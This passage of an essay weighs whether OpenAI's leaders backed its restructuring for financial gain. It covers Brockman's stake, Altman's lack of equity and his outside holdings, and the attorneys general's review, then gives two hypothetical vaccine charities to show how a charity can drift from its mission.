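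The defence is weaker for later decisions, because by 2025 the stake was no longer a gamble on an obscure laboratory. Brockman's journal entries about reaching a billion dollars show that he had thought about the money long before. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked him why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit. A founder can keep his shares and still be sincere, but giving them away would weaken the suspicion that he supported a change for the money. All seven founders of Anthropic have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and Altman has pledged at least half of his. A pledge helps more if it is made before a decision, because the person then expects to keep less when deciding.

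Altman's lack of equity is a point in his favour. A 7% stake would now be worth almost $60 billion if nothing had diluted it, so he has gone without a fortune that most founders would have taken. Investors told Goldman and colleagues that they like a chief executive to own shares because it aligns his interests with theirs, but a charity that wants its mission to come before profit has reason to prefer one who owns none.

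But he still had something to gain, though less than if he had owned shares. His stakes in OpenAI's partners rise in value if OpenAI buys from them, and in late 2024 he could reasonably have expected that OpenAI, as a more conventional company, would one day offer him shares. His reason for refusing shares had also weakened by 2025, because the other seven directors would have formed a disinterested majority even if he had owned some. On balance, his lack of equity makes greed for OpenAI shares an unlikely explanation of the restructuring, but ambition and his outside holdings remain possible explanations.

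OpenAI can also point out that the two attorneys general, who had no financial stake, reviewed the recapitalization. Their review resolves much of the suspicion about that deal, but not the questions about Reddit or Helion, which were separate transactions.

OpenAI adds that under the new structure, all shareholders, including the Foundation, benefit proportionally from any increase in value. But this gives the Foundation, even without its warrant, the same interest in increasing that value as the people it is supposed to restrain.

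### Two vaccine makers

A charity can drift from its mission without anyone making money from it. Suppose a charity exists to develop cheap vaccines for poor countries. Its trustees are unpaid, own no shares and have no outside investments. One year its scientists make progress on a rare disease that mostly affects rich people, and the trustees start receiving prizes and invitations to speak. They enjoy the attention and approve more of this work each year. After ten years, the rare-disease work takes up 80% of the budget and the charity supplies half as many cheap vaccines as before, though its website still promises to serve the poor.

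Suppose a second charity with the same purpose controls a company whose founders own shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A drug manufacturer offers to buy the company at twice its value if it stops selling vaccines to poor countries at cost. The founders would each make a fortune from the sale, so they leave the decision to directors who own no shares and have no ties to the buyer. The founders recommend refusing, and the directors refuse. The founders are still very rich, and the company supplies more cheap vaccines every year. It publishes the number of doses sent to each country, so a critic who distrusts the founders can check the figures with the health ministries that received them.
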